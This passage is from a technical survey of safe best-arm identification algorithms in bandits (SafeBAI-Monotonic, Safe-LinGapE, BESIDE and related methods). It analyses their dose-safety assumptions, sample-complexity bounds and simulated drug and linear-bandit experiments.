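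The safety constraint makes the problem much harder here than in the proportional model. In world A, a learner with no safety constraint could give drug 2 at dose 1.1, find that its effect is still about 0.2, and stop. For a safe learner, no number of trials is enough, even though the gap of 0.4 is large.

Capping the effect's slope at 1 excludes such a jump, but safe trials are still not enough. Drug 2's harm might follow its dose until just below the threshold and then almost level off, reaching it only at dose 2. Its effect could rise gradually from 0.2 at dose 1 to 0.9 at dose 2, making drug 2 the best. The closer the harm gets to the threshold before levelling off, the harder it is to tell this case from world A, so no fixed number of safe trials is enough for all such cases.

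### Trials just above the limit

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing trials with harm up to $h + \varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$, where the scientist chooses $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$. The threshold that defines the best drug is still $h$. For each drug, the learner runs a second series of doses, raising them by the same rule towards the higher limit. It stops raising the dose when the average harm minus $\varepsilon$ is at least $h$, because the dose is then at or above the true limit with high probability. Since effect never falls with dose, the effect at this dose is an upper bound on the drug's largest safe effect. In later epochs, the learner lowers this dose towards the limit by repeated halving, which tightens the bound. It drops a drug once its upper bound falls below the effect of another drug at a certified safe dose.

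SafeBAI-Monotonic does not meet the paper's own definition of a safe algorithm. According to its theorem, the algorithm uses only safe doses, but the proof allows harm up to $h + \varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$. Excess doses aren't rare, because the learner can't drop a drug until it has given a whole batch of patients a dose at or above the limit. With $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}} = 1/8$, the learner may need a tolerance of 1/64 to be sure that the dose has crossed the limit. At a noise variance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the batch would then need more than 4,000 patients.

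Whether this is acceptable depends on what the threshold represents. If regulators have already built some slack into it, a small excess may be harmless. If it is a hard limit, the scientist can run the algorithm with the threshold set to $h - \varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$, and every trial will stay within the real limit. But the algorithm will select the best drug for the stricter threshold, which may not be the best for the real one. In world B, for example, it would select drug 1.

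The extra trials also don't solve world B at the original threshold. The learner measures an effect of 0.2 just below the limit and 0.9 just above it, and can't determine on which side the jump lies. It won't recommend the wrong drug, but it will never stop. The algorithm therefore needs the cap on the effect's slope, which rules out such jumps.

### Using known slopes instead of excess doses

With a little more knowledge, the learner can rule out drugs from safe trials alone. Suppose harm rises by at least $\kappa$ per unit of dose, and effect by at most $r$. If the harm at a certified dose is at least $g_{\text{low}}$, the limit can be no more than $(h - g_{\text{low}})/\kappa$ above that dose. If the effect there is at most $f_{\text{high}}$, then

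$$f(b) \;\le\; f_{\text{high}} + \frac{r}{\kappa}\,(h - g_{\text{low}}).$$

For instance, let $h = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. A drug with a harm of at least 0.88 and an effect of at most 0.25 at its current dose can't have a safe effect above 0.49. If another drug has already shown a safe effect of 0.55, the learner can drop the first.

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) uses this elimination rule in an algorithm called M-SafeOpt. M-SafeOpt is designed to keep the total shortfall in reward small during the run, so it has no rule for stopping with a confident answer, but the elimination rule would work just as well in best-arm identification.

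They argue that the learner needs bounds on both slopes, or something similar. Without a cap on the effect's slope, a tiny error about the dose limit can hide a large change in effect, as in worlds A and B. Without a minimum slope for harm, the dose limit may be far above the current dose even when the measured harm is close to the threshold. If the harm curve levels off $\eta$ below the threshold, finding where it crosses takes a number of trials proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

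The bound on the total shortfall contains the factor $1 + r/\kappa$. In the proportional model the slopes are constant, so for a single drug $r/\kappa$ is $\theta/\mu$, the effect per unit of harm that also appears in the lower bound for that model. In both bounds, this ratio converts an error about harm into an error about effect.

The learner has to know $r$ and $\kappa$. Losalka and Scarlett computed them from the true functions in their experiments, but a real experimenter can't do that. They also tried wrong values. The algorithm's average shortfall fell more slowly when the values were too cautious, by factors of 2 and 5, and faster when they were too optimistic. However, they warn that optimistic values could make the algorithm discard the best option on a less well-behaved problem.

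### How many trials the algorithm needs

Wang and colleagues also assume a minimum harm slope $\kappa$ when they simplify their bound for SafeBAI-Monotonic, but the algorithm does not need to know its value. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of trials is at most

$$\log\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i \ne i^*}\frac{1 + 1/\kappa^3 + (1 + 1/\kappa)\,b_i^2/\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}^2}{\Delta_i^2} \;+\; \sum_i \Big[g_i^{-1}\big(h + \varepsilon_{\text{safe}} - \tfrac12\big) + g_i^{-1}\big(h - \tfrac12\big) - 2a_{0,i}\Big],$$

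where $g_i^{-1}(x)$ is the dose of drug $i$ at which harm equals $x$. The proof also uses the cap of 1 on the effect's slope, which the paper states in its text but leaves out of its numbered assumptions. The bound therefore relies on the same two conditions that would make excess doses unnecessary if the learner knew $\kappa$. In this setting, giving doses above the limit is a way of coping with not knowing how slowly harm can rise.

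The 1 in the numerator accounts for the trials ordinarily needed to compare drugs. The $1/\kappa^3$ factor has two sources. First, an error of $\varepsilon$ in harm becomes an error of up to $\varepsilon/\kappa$ in the dose limit, and hence in the effect, so the tolerance has to shrink to about $\kappa\Delta_i$. Each batch therefore needs a number of trials proportional to $1/(\kappa\Delta_i)^2$. Second, safe steps make less progress when the harm curve is flat, and the learner may need up to $5/\kappa$ of them in an epoch.

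The second sum arises because dosing starts low. It grows with the distance between the starting dose and the doses at which harm is half a unit below each of the two limits. In the first epoch every step is at least half a unit long, so the number of batches is proportional to that distance. As with SafeBAI-Linear, a smaller gap between drugs doesn't increase this sum.

The term with $1/\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}^2$ can be large because it multiplies $1/\Delta_i^2$. With $b_i = 1$, an allowance of 0.1 contributes a factor of at least 100. However, the $b_i^2$ in this term can't reflect a real sampling requirement, because doses have no natural zero in this model. Adding the same constant to all of them would change $b_i$ without changing the course of the run.

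The term arises because the proof measures the excess dose from zero. Measured from the limit, the excess is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}/\kappa$ when the learner first crosses, and it then roughly halves with each epoch, as the tolerance does. With that change, the rest of the argument gives each inferior drug a cost of about

$$\frac{1 + 1/\kappa^3}{\Delta_i^2} + \frac{1 + 1/\kappa}{\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}^2},$$

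again apart from constants, logarithms and the initial climb. For $\kappa = 0.5$, $b_i = 1$, $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}} = 0.1$ and a gap of 0.05, this comes to 3,900, whereas the published expression gives 123,600. The remaining dependence on $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ is easy to understand. To confirm that a dose lies in a band of width $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ above the limit, the learner has to measure harm to about that accuracy. A narrow band protects patients better but takes more of them, and the extra number becomes important when the band is much narrower than the gap.

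### The drug simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on sets of 3, 5, 10 and 20 simulated drugs, with a safety threshold of 0.3 and a noise variance of 0.1. Effect and harm followed logistic curves, a common choice in dose-finding research:

$$f_i(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_i a}}, \qquad g_i(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

The best drug had $\theta = 0.01$ and all the others had $\theta = 10$. Averaged over 20 runs, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed roughly half as many trials as SafeOpt for each number of drugs. With 20 drugs, its provisional choice also improved faster. SafeOpt became slow after about 5,000 trials because it has to update its Gaussian process after each trial.

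The example is highly stylised. The harm curve reaches 0.3 at a dose of about $-0.85$. If doses were literal amounts, even a zero dose would cause a harm of 0.5, so no drug could be given. Reading doses as logarithms solves this, since $-0.85$ then stands for 0.43 units of the drug. It also explains why the drug with the smallest $\theta$ is best, as a larger $\theta$ lowers the effect at negative doses.

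The choice between the drugs is also very easy. At the starting dose of $-3$, the best drug has an effect of 0.49 and the others have almost none. At the limit, the best drug's effect is 0.498 and the others' is 0.0002. The only difficulty is making sure that the other drugs don't suddenly improve before the limit. They improve suddenly only around a dose of 0, where the harm is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues report that neither method used an unsafe dose. For SafeBAI-Monotonic, "unsafe" can only mean above the extended limit, because its elimination rule requires doses with a harm of at least 0.3. The paper does not give the value of $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$. SafeOpt relies on smoothness and has no such allowance, so the two methods did not face quite the same task. The team also simplified both methods. They removed the part of the batch size that grows during the run to keep the overall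 error probability below $\delta$, and they fixed the width of SafeOpt's confidence band at 3 standard deviations. The comparison is therefore better evidence of typical speed than of the guarantees.

### What monotonicity adds to a Gaussian process

SafeBAI-Monotonic learns about each drug separately, whereas a Gaussian process can share information between similar options. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) studies such models when increasing one variable, the "safety variable", never reduces harm. In its example, the safety variable is the dose and the other variable is the patient's age. Harm may vary with age in any smooth way, but at a given age it never falls as the dose rises.

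For each age, M-SafeUCB finds the highest dose at which the upper confidence bound on harm is still within the threshold. Among these doses, it tries the one with the greatest uncertainty. It doesn't need a separate search for expanders, the points that SafeOpt tries because they might enlarge the known safe region. In the experiments, SafeOpt could take more than ten times as much computation as M-SafeUCB.

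Monotonicity also makes every safe point reachable. In a general safety problem, unsafe points may surround a safe region, and a learner that starts outside it can't reach it safely. Under monotonicity, if a dose is safe at some age, all lower doses are safe at that age too, so the learner can work up to it from zero. This assumes that a zero dose is safe at every age, which gives the learner a safe seed for each age.

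M-SafeUCB also has a better theoretical bound. SafeOpt's guarantee requires more trials as the number of points in the reachable safe set grows, while M-SafeUCB's does not depend on that number and holds even for continuous variables. Part of the difference may come from SafeOpt's analysis, since Losalka and Scarlett point out that a fairly trivial repeated-sampling method could improve on SafeOpt's guarantee.

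M-SafeUCB treats harm and reward as the same quantity, so no option can have a safe value above $h$. The threshold therefore provides the missing upper bound, which avoids the problem of worlds A and B. This works for finding the highest tolerable dose at each age, but not for choosing between drugs whose effects differ at equal harm. M-SafeOpt handles that choice with separate effect and harm functions, so the two slopes must be known.

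In a simulated trial with a harm of $1/(1 + e^{-5da})$ at dose $d$ and age $a$ (on a scale from 0 to 2) and a safety threshold of 0.9, M-SafeUCB traced the safe boundary almost exactly without giving an unsafe dose. The highest safe dose falls from 0.44 at age 1 to 0.22 at age 2. SafeOpt and a simple method that always tries the most uncertain safe point also stayed safe and found the boundary about as well, so M-SafeUCB's advantage was mainly in computing time and in trying doses closer to the limit. The measurements had no noise and each experiment had only five repetitions, so this was a weak test of the safety guarantee.

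## Safe-LinGapE: options that share unknown parameters

With SafeBAI-Linear and SafeBAI-Monotonic, the learner can find out about a drug only by giving it to patients. In a *linear bandit*, trials of one option also give information about the others. Each option $i$ has a known list of $d$ numbers, its *feature vector* $x_i$, and a single unknown vector $\theta$ determines the mean reward of every option:

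$$x_i^\top\theta = x_{i1}\theta_1 + \dots + x_{id}\theta_d.$$

Suppose an option with features (1, 0) has a mean reward of 2, and one with features (0, 1) has a mean reward of 1. An option with features (0.6, 0.8) must have a mean reward of 2, whether or not the learner ever tries it. With a thousand options and five features, the learner estimates five unknown numbers instead of a thousand.

Shang and colleagues add a safety constraint to this model. A second unknown vector $\mu$ determines harm, and the learner can try an option at any level $a$ between 0 and 1, which scales reward and harm together. Option $i$ at level $a$ has mean reward $a\,x_i^\top\theta$ and mean harm $a\,x_i^\top\mu$, and it is safe if the harm is at most $h$. (Shang and colleagues actually define safety by a signal that must stay above a negative threshold, but they reverse the inequality in one guarantee, and another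 makes sense only if the signal is positive. Treating harm as a positive quantity throughout removes the conflict.)

In the base-station example, $x_i$ could list how much a configuration changes the power at each station, with harm measured as the drop in service quality. At level 0.2, the company would make a fifth of each change. The learner knows a starting level $a_0$ at which every option is safe.

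Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, state a more general version of this requirement. Their learner knows one safe action. Every point on the straight line from that action to any other must also be available, so that the learner can gradually approach an action that may be unsafe. The levels of Shang and colleagues are the special case in which the known safe action is to do nothing.

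### Certifying a level for every option

Safe-LinGapE has two phases. In the first, the learner picks options uniformly at random and tries each at level $a_0$. It measures reward and harm, and estimates $\theta$ and $\mu$ by least squares. The information from these trials accumulates in the matrix

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s a_s^2\, x_s x_s^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty about an option $x$ is proportional to $\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, which is small if the learner has often tried options that point in similar directions. Levels enter as squares, as doses do in the proportional model, so the learner needs 25 trials at level 0.2 to get as much information as from one trial at full strength.

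With high probability, the harm of every option at full strength is at most $x_i^\top\hat\mu + \beta\|x_i\|_{V^{-1}}$. The factor $\beta$ does the same job as in the Gaussian-process band, and it grows slowly with the number of trials. The learner divides the threshold by this upper bound to get the certified level, or cap:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{h}{x_i^\top\hat\mu + \beta\,\|x_i\|_{V^{-1}}} \quad\text{if the denominator exceeds } h, \text{ and } \bar a_i = 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

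SafeBAI-Linear uses the same formula with a different error term. If $h = 0.5$, the estimated harm is 0.9, and the error term is 0.35, the learner may use the option at level 0.4.

All the caps come from one confidence region for $\mu$. If that region contains the true $\mu$, every option is safe at its cap. The caps stay fixed during the second phase, so every later trial is safe too. The whole run is therefore safe if this single event, which has probability $1-\delta$, occurs.

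Shang and colleagues instead add up a failure probability for each trial, which makes their stated condition much stricter than necessary. It requires the allowed probability of an unsafe trial to be larger than that of a wrong answer. In their experiment, where the failure probability is 0.001 and a run lasts more than 4,000 trials, the condition would give no safety guarantee, while the simpler argument gives a guarantee of 99.9%.

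### Separating the two leading options

The second phase adapts LinGapE, an unconstrained method that Xu, Honda and Sugiyama published in 2018. In each round, the learner finds the option with the highest estimated reward at its certified level. It then finds the option that could beat this leader by the most, given the remaining uncertainty. If this margin is at most $\varepsilon$, the learner stops and returns the leader. Otherwise, it tries the option that most reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the two. It always tries an option at its cap, because a lower level would give less information.

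Shang and colleagues give two ways to choose that option. The greedy one picks the option whose next trial would reduce the uncertainty most. The other calculates the ideal proportion of trials for each option and picks the option furthest behind its share. They report that the two perform about equally well, but they analyze only the second.

The most useful option to try may be neither of the two leaders. The test problem, which Shang and colleagues adapted from a standard hard case by Soare and co-workers, has three features and a threshold of $h = 0.5$, with $\theta = (2, 0, 0)$ and $\mu = (0, 1, 0)$:

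| Option | Features | Mean reward | Harm at full strength | Highest safe level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.995, 0.0998, 0) | 1.99 | 0.0998 | 1 |

Options 1 and 4 are nearly tied. Their feature vectors differ by $(0.005, -0.0998, 0)$, so to tell them apart the learner mainly has to estimate the reward parameter of the second feature. Option 2 measures that parameter, so it is the best source of information even though it cannot be the answer. It is also the only option that is unsafe at full strength.

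The formula behind LinGapE's ideal proportions gives the size of the loss. The learner estimates the difference between the leaders by writing it as a weighted sum of the options at their permitted levels. Let $W$ be the smallest possible total of the absolute weights. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best division of $n$ trials estimates the difference with variance $\sigma^2W^2/n$, so the number of trials needed is proportional to $W^2$. $W$ is $0.005 + 0.0998/a$ if the learner relies on option 2 at level $a$, and 2 if it compares options 1 and 4 directly, with weights 1 and $-1$.

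| Permitted level of option 2 | Smallest W | Trials needed, relative to full strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.504 | 23 |
| 0.05 or lower | 2 | 364 |

At half strength, each trial of option 2 gives a quarter of the information, so the learner needs almost four times as many trials. If the permitted level is below about 0.05, the learner does better to ignore option 2 and compare the leaders directly, which limits the increase in trials to a factor of 364.

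The increase also depends on which other options are available. An option with features $(0, -1, 0)$ would give the same information as option 2, and because its harm is $-1$, the learner could use it at full strength. Adding it would remove the loss entirely. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) found that a safety constraint caused notably little loss in simulated linear bandits and attributed this to generalisation between actions. The task there was policy evaluation, where many different actions can supply the information, whereas in the test problem above almost all of it has to come from one risky option.

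### The error left by the first phase

Let $a_*$ be the true highest safe level of the best option $x_*$, and $\bar a_*$ its certified level. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward of the returned option, at its certified level, falls short of the best safe reward by at most

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\bar a_*}{a_*}\Big)\,a_*x_*^\top\theta \;+\; \varepsilon.$$

If the true limit is 0.5, the certified level is 0.4 and the best safe reward is 1, the shortfall can be as large as $0.2 + \varepsilon$. (In the theorem itself, Shang and colleagues multiply by the reward at full strength, which gives a looser bound than their proof does.)

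This error can lead the learner to the wrong option. Suppose two options have best safe rewards of 2 and 1.8, and the learner has certified the first at 80% of its limit and the second at 95%. It then compares rewards of 1.6 and 1.71, and returns the second. More trials in the second phase would only make the learner more confident in the wrong option, because the caps no longer change. SafeBAI-Linear avoids this by recalculating its safe doses after every epoch.

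The first phase therefore has to be long enough to make the caps accurate. Write $v$ for the best safe reward $a_*x_*^\top\theta$ and $m$ for the best option's harm at full strength, $x_*^\top\mu$. Let $\rho$ be the information that an average first-phase trial gives about the least-explored direction, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the mean of $a_0^2xx^\top$, with a deduction for the randomness of the draws. Following the steps of the proof, the total error is at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of first-phase trials satisfies

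$$T \;\ge\; \frac{4\beta^2\,\|x_*\|^2}{\rho\,m^2}\Big(\frac{2v}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)^2.$$

The theorem and its proof differ in how $\rho$ enters and how large the deduction is. Half of the permitted error goes to the caps and half to the second phase.

The required number of trials can be very large. With the four feature vectors above and a starting level of 0.2, $\rho$ is about 0.01. If the best option had $v = m = \|x_*\| = 1$, the condition would require about 470,000 trials for $\beta = 1.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Since $\rho$ is proportional to $a_0^2$, halving the starting level would quadruple that number. A low starting level increases the number of trials much more here than in SafeBAI-Linear, because Safe-LinGapE stays at that level for the whole first phase.

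The learner also can't check the condition, because it doesn't know which option is best, how good it is or how harmful. Shang and colleagues say the first phase lasts until the best safe option is in the certified set, but the learner can't observe that either. In their experiment, they fix the length of the phase. The learner could instead calculate a certified unsafe level for each option, as SafeBAI-Linear does, and continue the phase until the safe and unsafe levels are close for every option that might still be best.

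The proof works out only the case in which the best option is unsafe at full strength. In the test problem the best option causes no harm, so $m = 0$ and the formula gives an infinite number of trials. The number actually needed is modest, because the learner only has to show that the harm of option 1 at full strength is below 0.5.

### The experiment

Shang and colleagues ran the test problem with a starting level of 0.2 and a first phase of 800 trials. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in the reward and 0.1 in the harm. Over 10 runs, Safe-LinGapE stopped after an average of 4,254 trials, none of them unsafe. Ordinary LinGapE stopped after 1,915 trials, of which 93.5% were unsafe.

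It is unclear whether these totals include the 800 forced trials, but the reported percentage suggests that they don't. Only option 2 can be unsafe, and it accounts for about 200 of the forced trials. If the 1,915 trials included all 800, at most 1,315 could have been unsafe, or 69%, which is below the reported percentage. Assuming that the percentage and the total refer to the same trials, the full runs lasted about 5,054 trials with the safety requirement and 2,715 without it. Safety therefore made the run 1.9 times as long, or 2.2 times if only the second phase counts.

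Both ratios are well below the 3.8 in the table. LinGapE tried option 2 about 1,790 times at full strength. Even if Safe-LinGapE had spent all 4,254 trials on option 2 at the true limit, it would have collected only as much information as 1,064 full-strength trials. The caps were probably below the true limit. If the learner assumes that the length of $\mu$ is at most 1, its cap on option 2 after the first phase should be about 0.35, which would make the second phase nearly eight times as long.

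One possible explanation is that the caps also changed the comparison. On the same assumption, the upper bound on option 4's harm after the first phase is about 0.49, so noise would push it over 0.5 in some runs, and the learner would then cap an option that is safe at full strength. At a level of 0.98, option 4 has a reward of 1.95 instead of 1.99. This makes the gap between the leaders five times as large, so the learner can stop much sooner. If that happened, the experiment understates how much safety slows the learner on the original problem.

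The absence of unsafe trials is also weaker evidence than it looks. Within a run, every second-phase trial of option 2 relies on the same estimate of harm, so the 42,540 safe trials amount to only 10 independent tests of the caps. The accuracy of the answers is also hard to judge, because Shang and colleagues report no error rates and set $\varepsilon$ equal to the gap between options 1 and 4, so either option would count as correct.

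In further runs, a longer first phase gave a better estimate of option 2's limit. As the number of features grew, both methods' stopping times rose roughly linearly, and Safe-LinGapE's safety record did not worsen.

### Moving caps and the missing lower bound

Trials in the second phase can measure harm as well as reward, so the learner could keep raising its caps. Shang and colleagues say this can shorten the run, but they show no comparison with fixed caps and leave the analysis to future work.

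Similar methods exist for regret minimization. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, also begin with random trials in a known safe set, but their learner goes on enlarging the set in the second phase. Pacchiano and colleagues recalculate the safe set in every round and prove a bound on the regret. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the known safe action has reward $r_0$ and harm $c_0$, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most about

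$$\Big(1 + \frac{1 - r_0}{h - c_0}\Big)\,d\sqrt{T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A safe start that is far from the threshold and already performs well therefore makes learning cheaper.

Their proof must handle rounds in which the best action lies outside the certified set. To handle them, the learner widens its confidence bounds for reward more than those for harm. Some mixture of the best action and the safe one is always certified, and with enough widening, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the true reward of the best action. With $r_0 = 0.2$ and $h - c_0 = 0.4$, the reward bounds must be five times their usual width if the harm bounds are not widened.

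This doesn't carry over directly to best-arm identification, because a learner that minimizes regret tries actions that might have a high reward. In the test problem, it would soon stop using option 2, whose reward is zero, even though that option gives the most information about which of the two leading options is better.

No lower bound is known for this setting either, so Shang and colleagues chose a method based on gaps, which doesn't need such a bound to choose its trials. We can easily get a partial bound by assuming the learner knows the true limits, treating each option at its limit as an ordinary arm, and applying the theory of unconstrained linear bandits. This bound accounts for the almost fourfold loss from using option 2 at half strength, but not for the trials needed to find the limits. When each drug has its own parameters, the nearly matching bounds of Wang and colleagues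 show that certifying doses adds little if the gaps are small. Nobody has shown whether this is also true when the options share parameters.

Work on regret suggests that gaps alone may not determine how hard a problem is. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* shows that on some problems with large gaps, the learner must still incur regret or safety violations of order $\sqrt{T}$ because it can't estimate the constraints precisely enough.

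As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a lower bound for safe sampling in this setting or an analysis of moving caps for best-arm identification. The closest results require only the returned answer to be safe. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), which introduced BESIDE, gives a lower bound of this kind for linear bandits. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) also allows violations during learning. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu) proves lower bounds for linear bandits with several unknown constraints and gives an algorithm that matches them as $\delta$ tends to zero, but the constraints apply to the recommended policy. Lower bounds of this type also hold for a learner that samples safely, since it has fewer trials to choose from, but they can be far too low for it because they allow the learner to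 try option 2 at full strength.

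## BESIDE and later methods: only the final answer must be safe

In the Safe-LinGapE test problem, the most informative option is unsafe at full strength, and limiting it to half strength nearly quadruples the number of trials. A learner that only has to return a safe option can sample the most informative option at full strength, but it still has to learn which options are safe. Comparing it with a learner that must also sample safely therefore separates the trials needed to learn the constraint from the extra trials caused by obeying it while sampling.

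*Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, by Romain Camilleri and colleagues, introduced BESIDE (Best Safe Arm Identification), which works under this weaker requirement. It uses the linear model of Safe-LinGapE without the adjustable levels. There can be several types of harm, each with its own $\mu$, and an option is safe if none of them exceeds $h$. The options the learner tries can differ from those it may return. For example, it could test ingredients one at a time and then recommend a mixture.

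With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned option's reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best safe option, and its harm is at most $h + \varepsilon$. So even the final answer can be slightly unsafe, unless the user lowers the threshold by $\varepsilon$, as with SafeBAI-Monotonic.

### Two ways to divide the trials

Suppose the learner gives each option $x$ a share $\lambda_x$ of its trials, and let $A = \sum_x \lambda_x xx^\top$. After $n$ trials with noise of variance 1, its estimate of the harm of an option $z$ has variance of about $\|z\|^2_{A^{-1}}/n$, and its estimate of the difference in reward between $z$ and $z'$ has variance of about $\|z-z'\|^2_{A^{-1}}/n$. The learner should choose shares that minimize the largest $\|z\|^2_{A^{-1}}$ to judge safety (the safety design), and the largest $\|z-z'\|^2_{A^{-1}}$ to compare rewards (the difference design).

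These shares can be very different. If two mixtures contain the same amount of an ingredient, the learner can ignore that ingredient when it compares their rewards, but it needs to know the ingredient's harm to tell whether either mixture is safe.

BESIDE works in rounds and halves its error tolerance each time. In each round, the learner follows the safety design to estimate the harm of every option and certifies those that are clearly safe. It then follows a difference design to estimate how far each option's reward falls below that of the best certified option. The learner accepts a larger error in an option's harm estimate if earlier rounds have shown that the option is far from the safety limit on either side, or that its reward is much lower than a certified option's.

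Write $s(z) = h - z^\top\mu$ for an option's safety margin, which is negative if the option is unsafe, and $\Delta(z)$ for its gap, which is negative for an unsafe option with a higher reward than the best safe one. If there is one type of harm and the best safe option $z_*$ has a wide margin, the number of trials is at most

$$\log\frac{1}{\delta}\left[\min_\lambda\max_{z}\frac{\|z\|_{A^{-1}}^2}{\big(|s(z)|+\Delta(z)_+\big)^2}\;+\;\min_\lambda\max_{z\ne z_*}\frac{\|z-z_*\|_{A^{-1}}^2}{\big((-s(z))_++\Delta(z)_+\big)^2}\right],$$

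up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $x_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is the cost of judging safety and the second is the cost of comparing rewards. A large gap reduces both, and so does being far over the limit. If $z_*$ is close to the limit, the bound is higher, because the learner can reject an option as inferior only after it has certified a better one.

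### Rejecting an option by the easier test

Camilleri and colleagues illustrate the bound with three options that share no parameters. The first is comfortably safe and has the highest reward. The second is almost as good but very unsafe, and the third is only just unsafe but has a low reward. Suppose that $h = 0.5$ and that the values are as follows:

| Option | Reward | Harm | Cost of showing that it is inferior | Cost of showing that it is unsafe |
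|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | best | safe |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1/0.02² = 2,500 | 1/0.4² = 6.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1/0.5² = 4 | 1/0.01² = 10,000 |

BESIDE rejects option 2 because its harm is too high and option 3 because its reward is too low. It also has to certify option 1, which adds 6.25 and brings the total to 16.5, to be multiplied by $\log(1/\delta)$ and a constant. For a learner that first determined whether each option was safe, the figure would be 10,000 for option 3 alone.

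Without the constraint, the learner would have to separate options 1 and 2 by their rewards, and the total would be about 2,500. The constraint makes the problem about 150 times easier here. Requiring safe sampling would make it harder. Because the options share no parameters, a learner that started from option 1 could never try the other two, so it could not rule them out.

The learner doesn't know in advance which test will be easier, so it has to pursue both until one gives a result. The lower bound that Camilleri and colleagues prove leaves out this extra sampling, because it holds even for a learner that already knows the best option and the easier way to reject each of the others, and only has to confirm this. BESIDE does not match the bound in general, and they conjecture that the bound is too low.

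### Why one design is not enough

A problem with two mixtures shows what happens if the learner uses only the difference design. The learner can test two ingredients separately, but it doesn't know that a mixture's reward equals its amount of ingredient 1 and its harm equals its amount of ingredient 2. The threshold is $h = 0.5 + \alpha/2$ for some small $\alpha$.

| | Ingredient 1 (reward) | Ingredient 2 (harm) | Safety margin |
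|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $\alpha/2$ |
| Mixture 2 | 0.75 | $0.5+\alpha$ | $-\alpha/2$ |

Mixture 2 has the higher reward, so the learner can reject it only by showing that it is unsafe. The mixtures differ by 0.5 in ingredient 1 and by $\alpha$ in ingredient 2. The difference design divides the trials in that ratio, so ingredient 2 gets a share of only about $2\alpha$. To show that mixture 2 is over the limit, the learner must measure the harm of ingredient 2 to an accuracy of about $\alpha$. This takes on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ trials of that ingredient, and so $1/\alpha^3$ trials in all. BESIDE divides its trials roughly equally and needs about $1/\alpha^2$ in all. If $\alpha$ is slightly more than $2\varepsilon$, mixture 1 is the only acceptable answer, and the totals are on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ for the difference design and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for BESIDE.

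For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the standard lower-bound argument using alternative problem instances gives a minimum of about 2.3 million trials with the difference design and 270,000 with the best division of trials. The first minimum is about 9 times the second, and this ratio rises to about 80 for $\alpha = 0.001$.

Using only the safety design can also waste trials. In a second problem from Camilleri and colleagues, both options are clearly safe and differ mainly in a feature that contributes little to either. The safety design neglects that feature and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ trials, while BESIDE needs about $1/\varepsilon$.

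### The worst case with and without a constraint

Camilleri and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, finding the best safe option is no harder than finding the best option. Their argument assumes that the learner can try every option it might return. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz then guarantees that the trials can be divided among the options so that $\|z\|^2_{A^{-1}}$ is at most $d$ for every option, where $d$ is the number of features. Each trial measures both reward and harm, so after about $d/\varepsilon^2$ trials, ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner knows every option's reward and harm to within $\varepsilon$. It can then pick the best of the options that look safe. Measuring more types of harm increases the number of trials by only a logarithmic factor.

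One of the omitted factors is the logarithm of the number of options. With about $2^d$ options, this factor is proportional to $d$, so the total becomes $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wagenmaker and co-workers had already proved that some unconstrained problems of this size need that many trials.

This result compares the hardest problems of each type, so a constraint can still make a particular problem harder, for example when one option is far better than the rest but barely within the limit.

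The argument fails under safe sampling because the learner is not allowed to try every option. If it could use each option only at a tenth of full strength, every trial would give a hundredth of the information, and the same argument would give $100d/\varepsilon^2$ trials. If the permitted trials give no information about some parameter, as in the three-option example, no finite number is enough. A similar worst-case guarantee for safe sampling therefore requires further assumptions about which trials are safe. Camilleri and colleagues leave safety during exploration as an open problem.

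### Experiments with BESIDE

No earlier algorithm handled this problem in linear bandits, so Camilleri and colleagues compared BESIDE with a simple two-stage method. That method first estimates the safety of every option to the required accuracy, then looks for the best of those that pass. In one test, every option was safe and independent of the others, but the best was very hard to certify and the runner-up was easy. BESIDE needed fewer trials than the two-stage method, and only about half as many with 100 options. It also did better on randomly generated linear problems and beat the difference design on the problem with two mixtures.

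A factor of two is small compared with the savings in the three-option example. One reason may be that the first test used $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a tolerance so loose that even the two-stage method never has to measure a small margin accurately.

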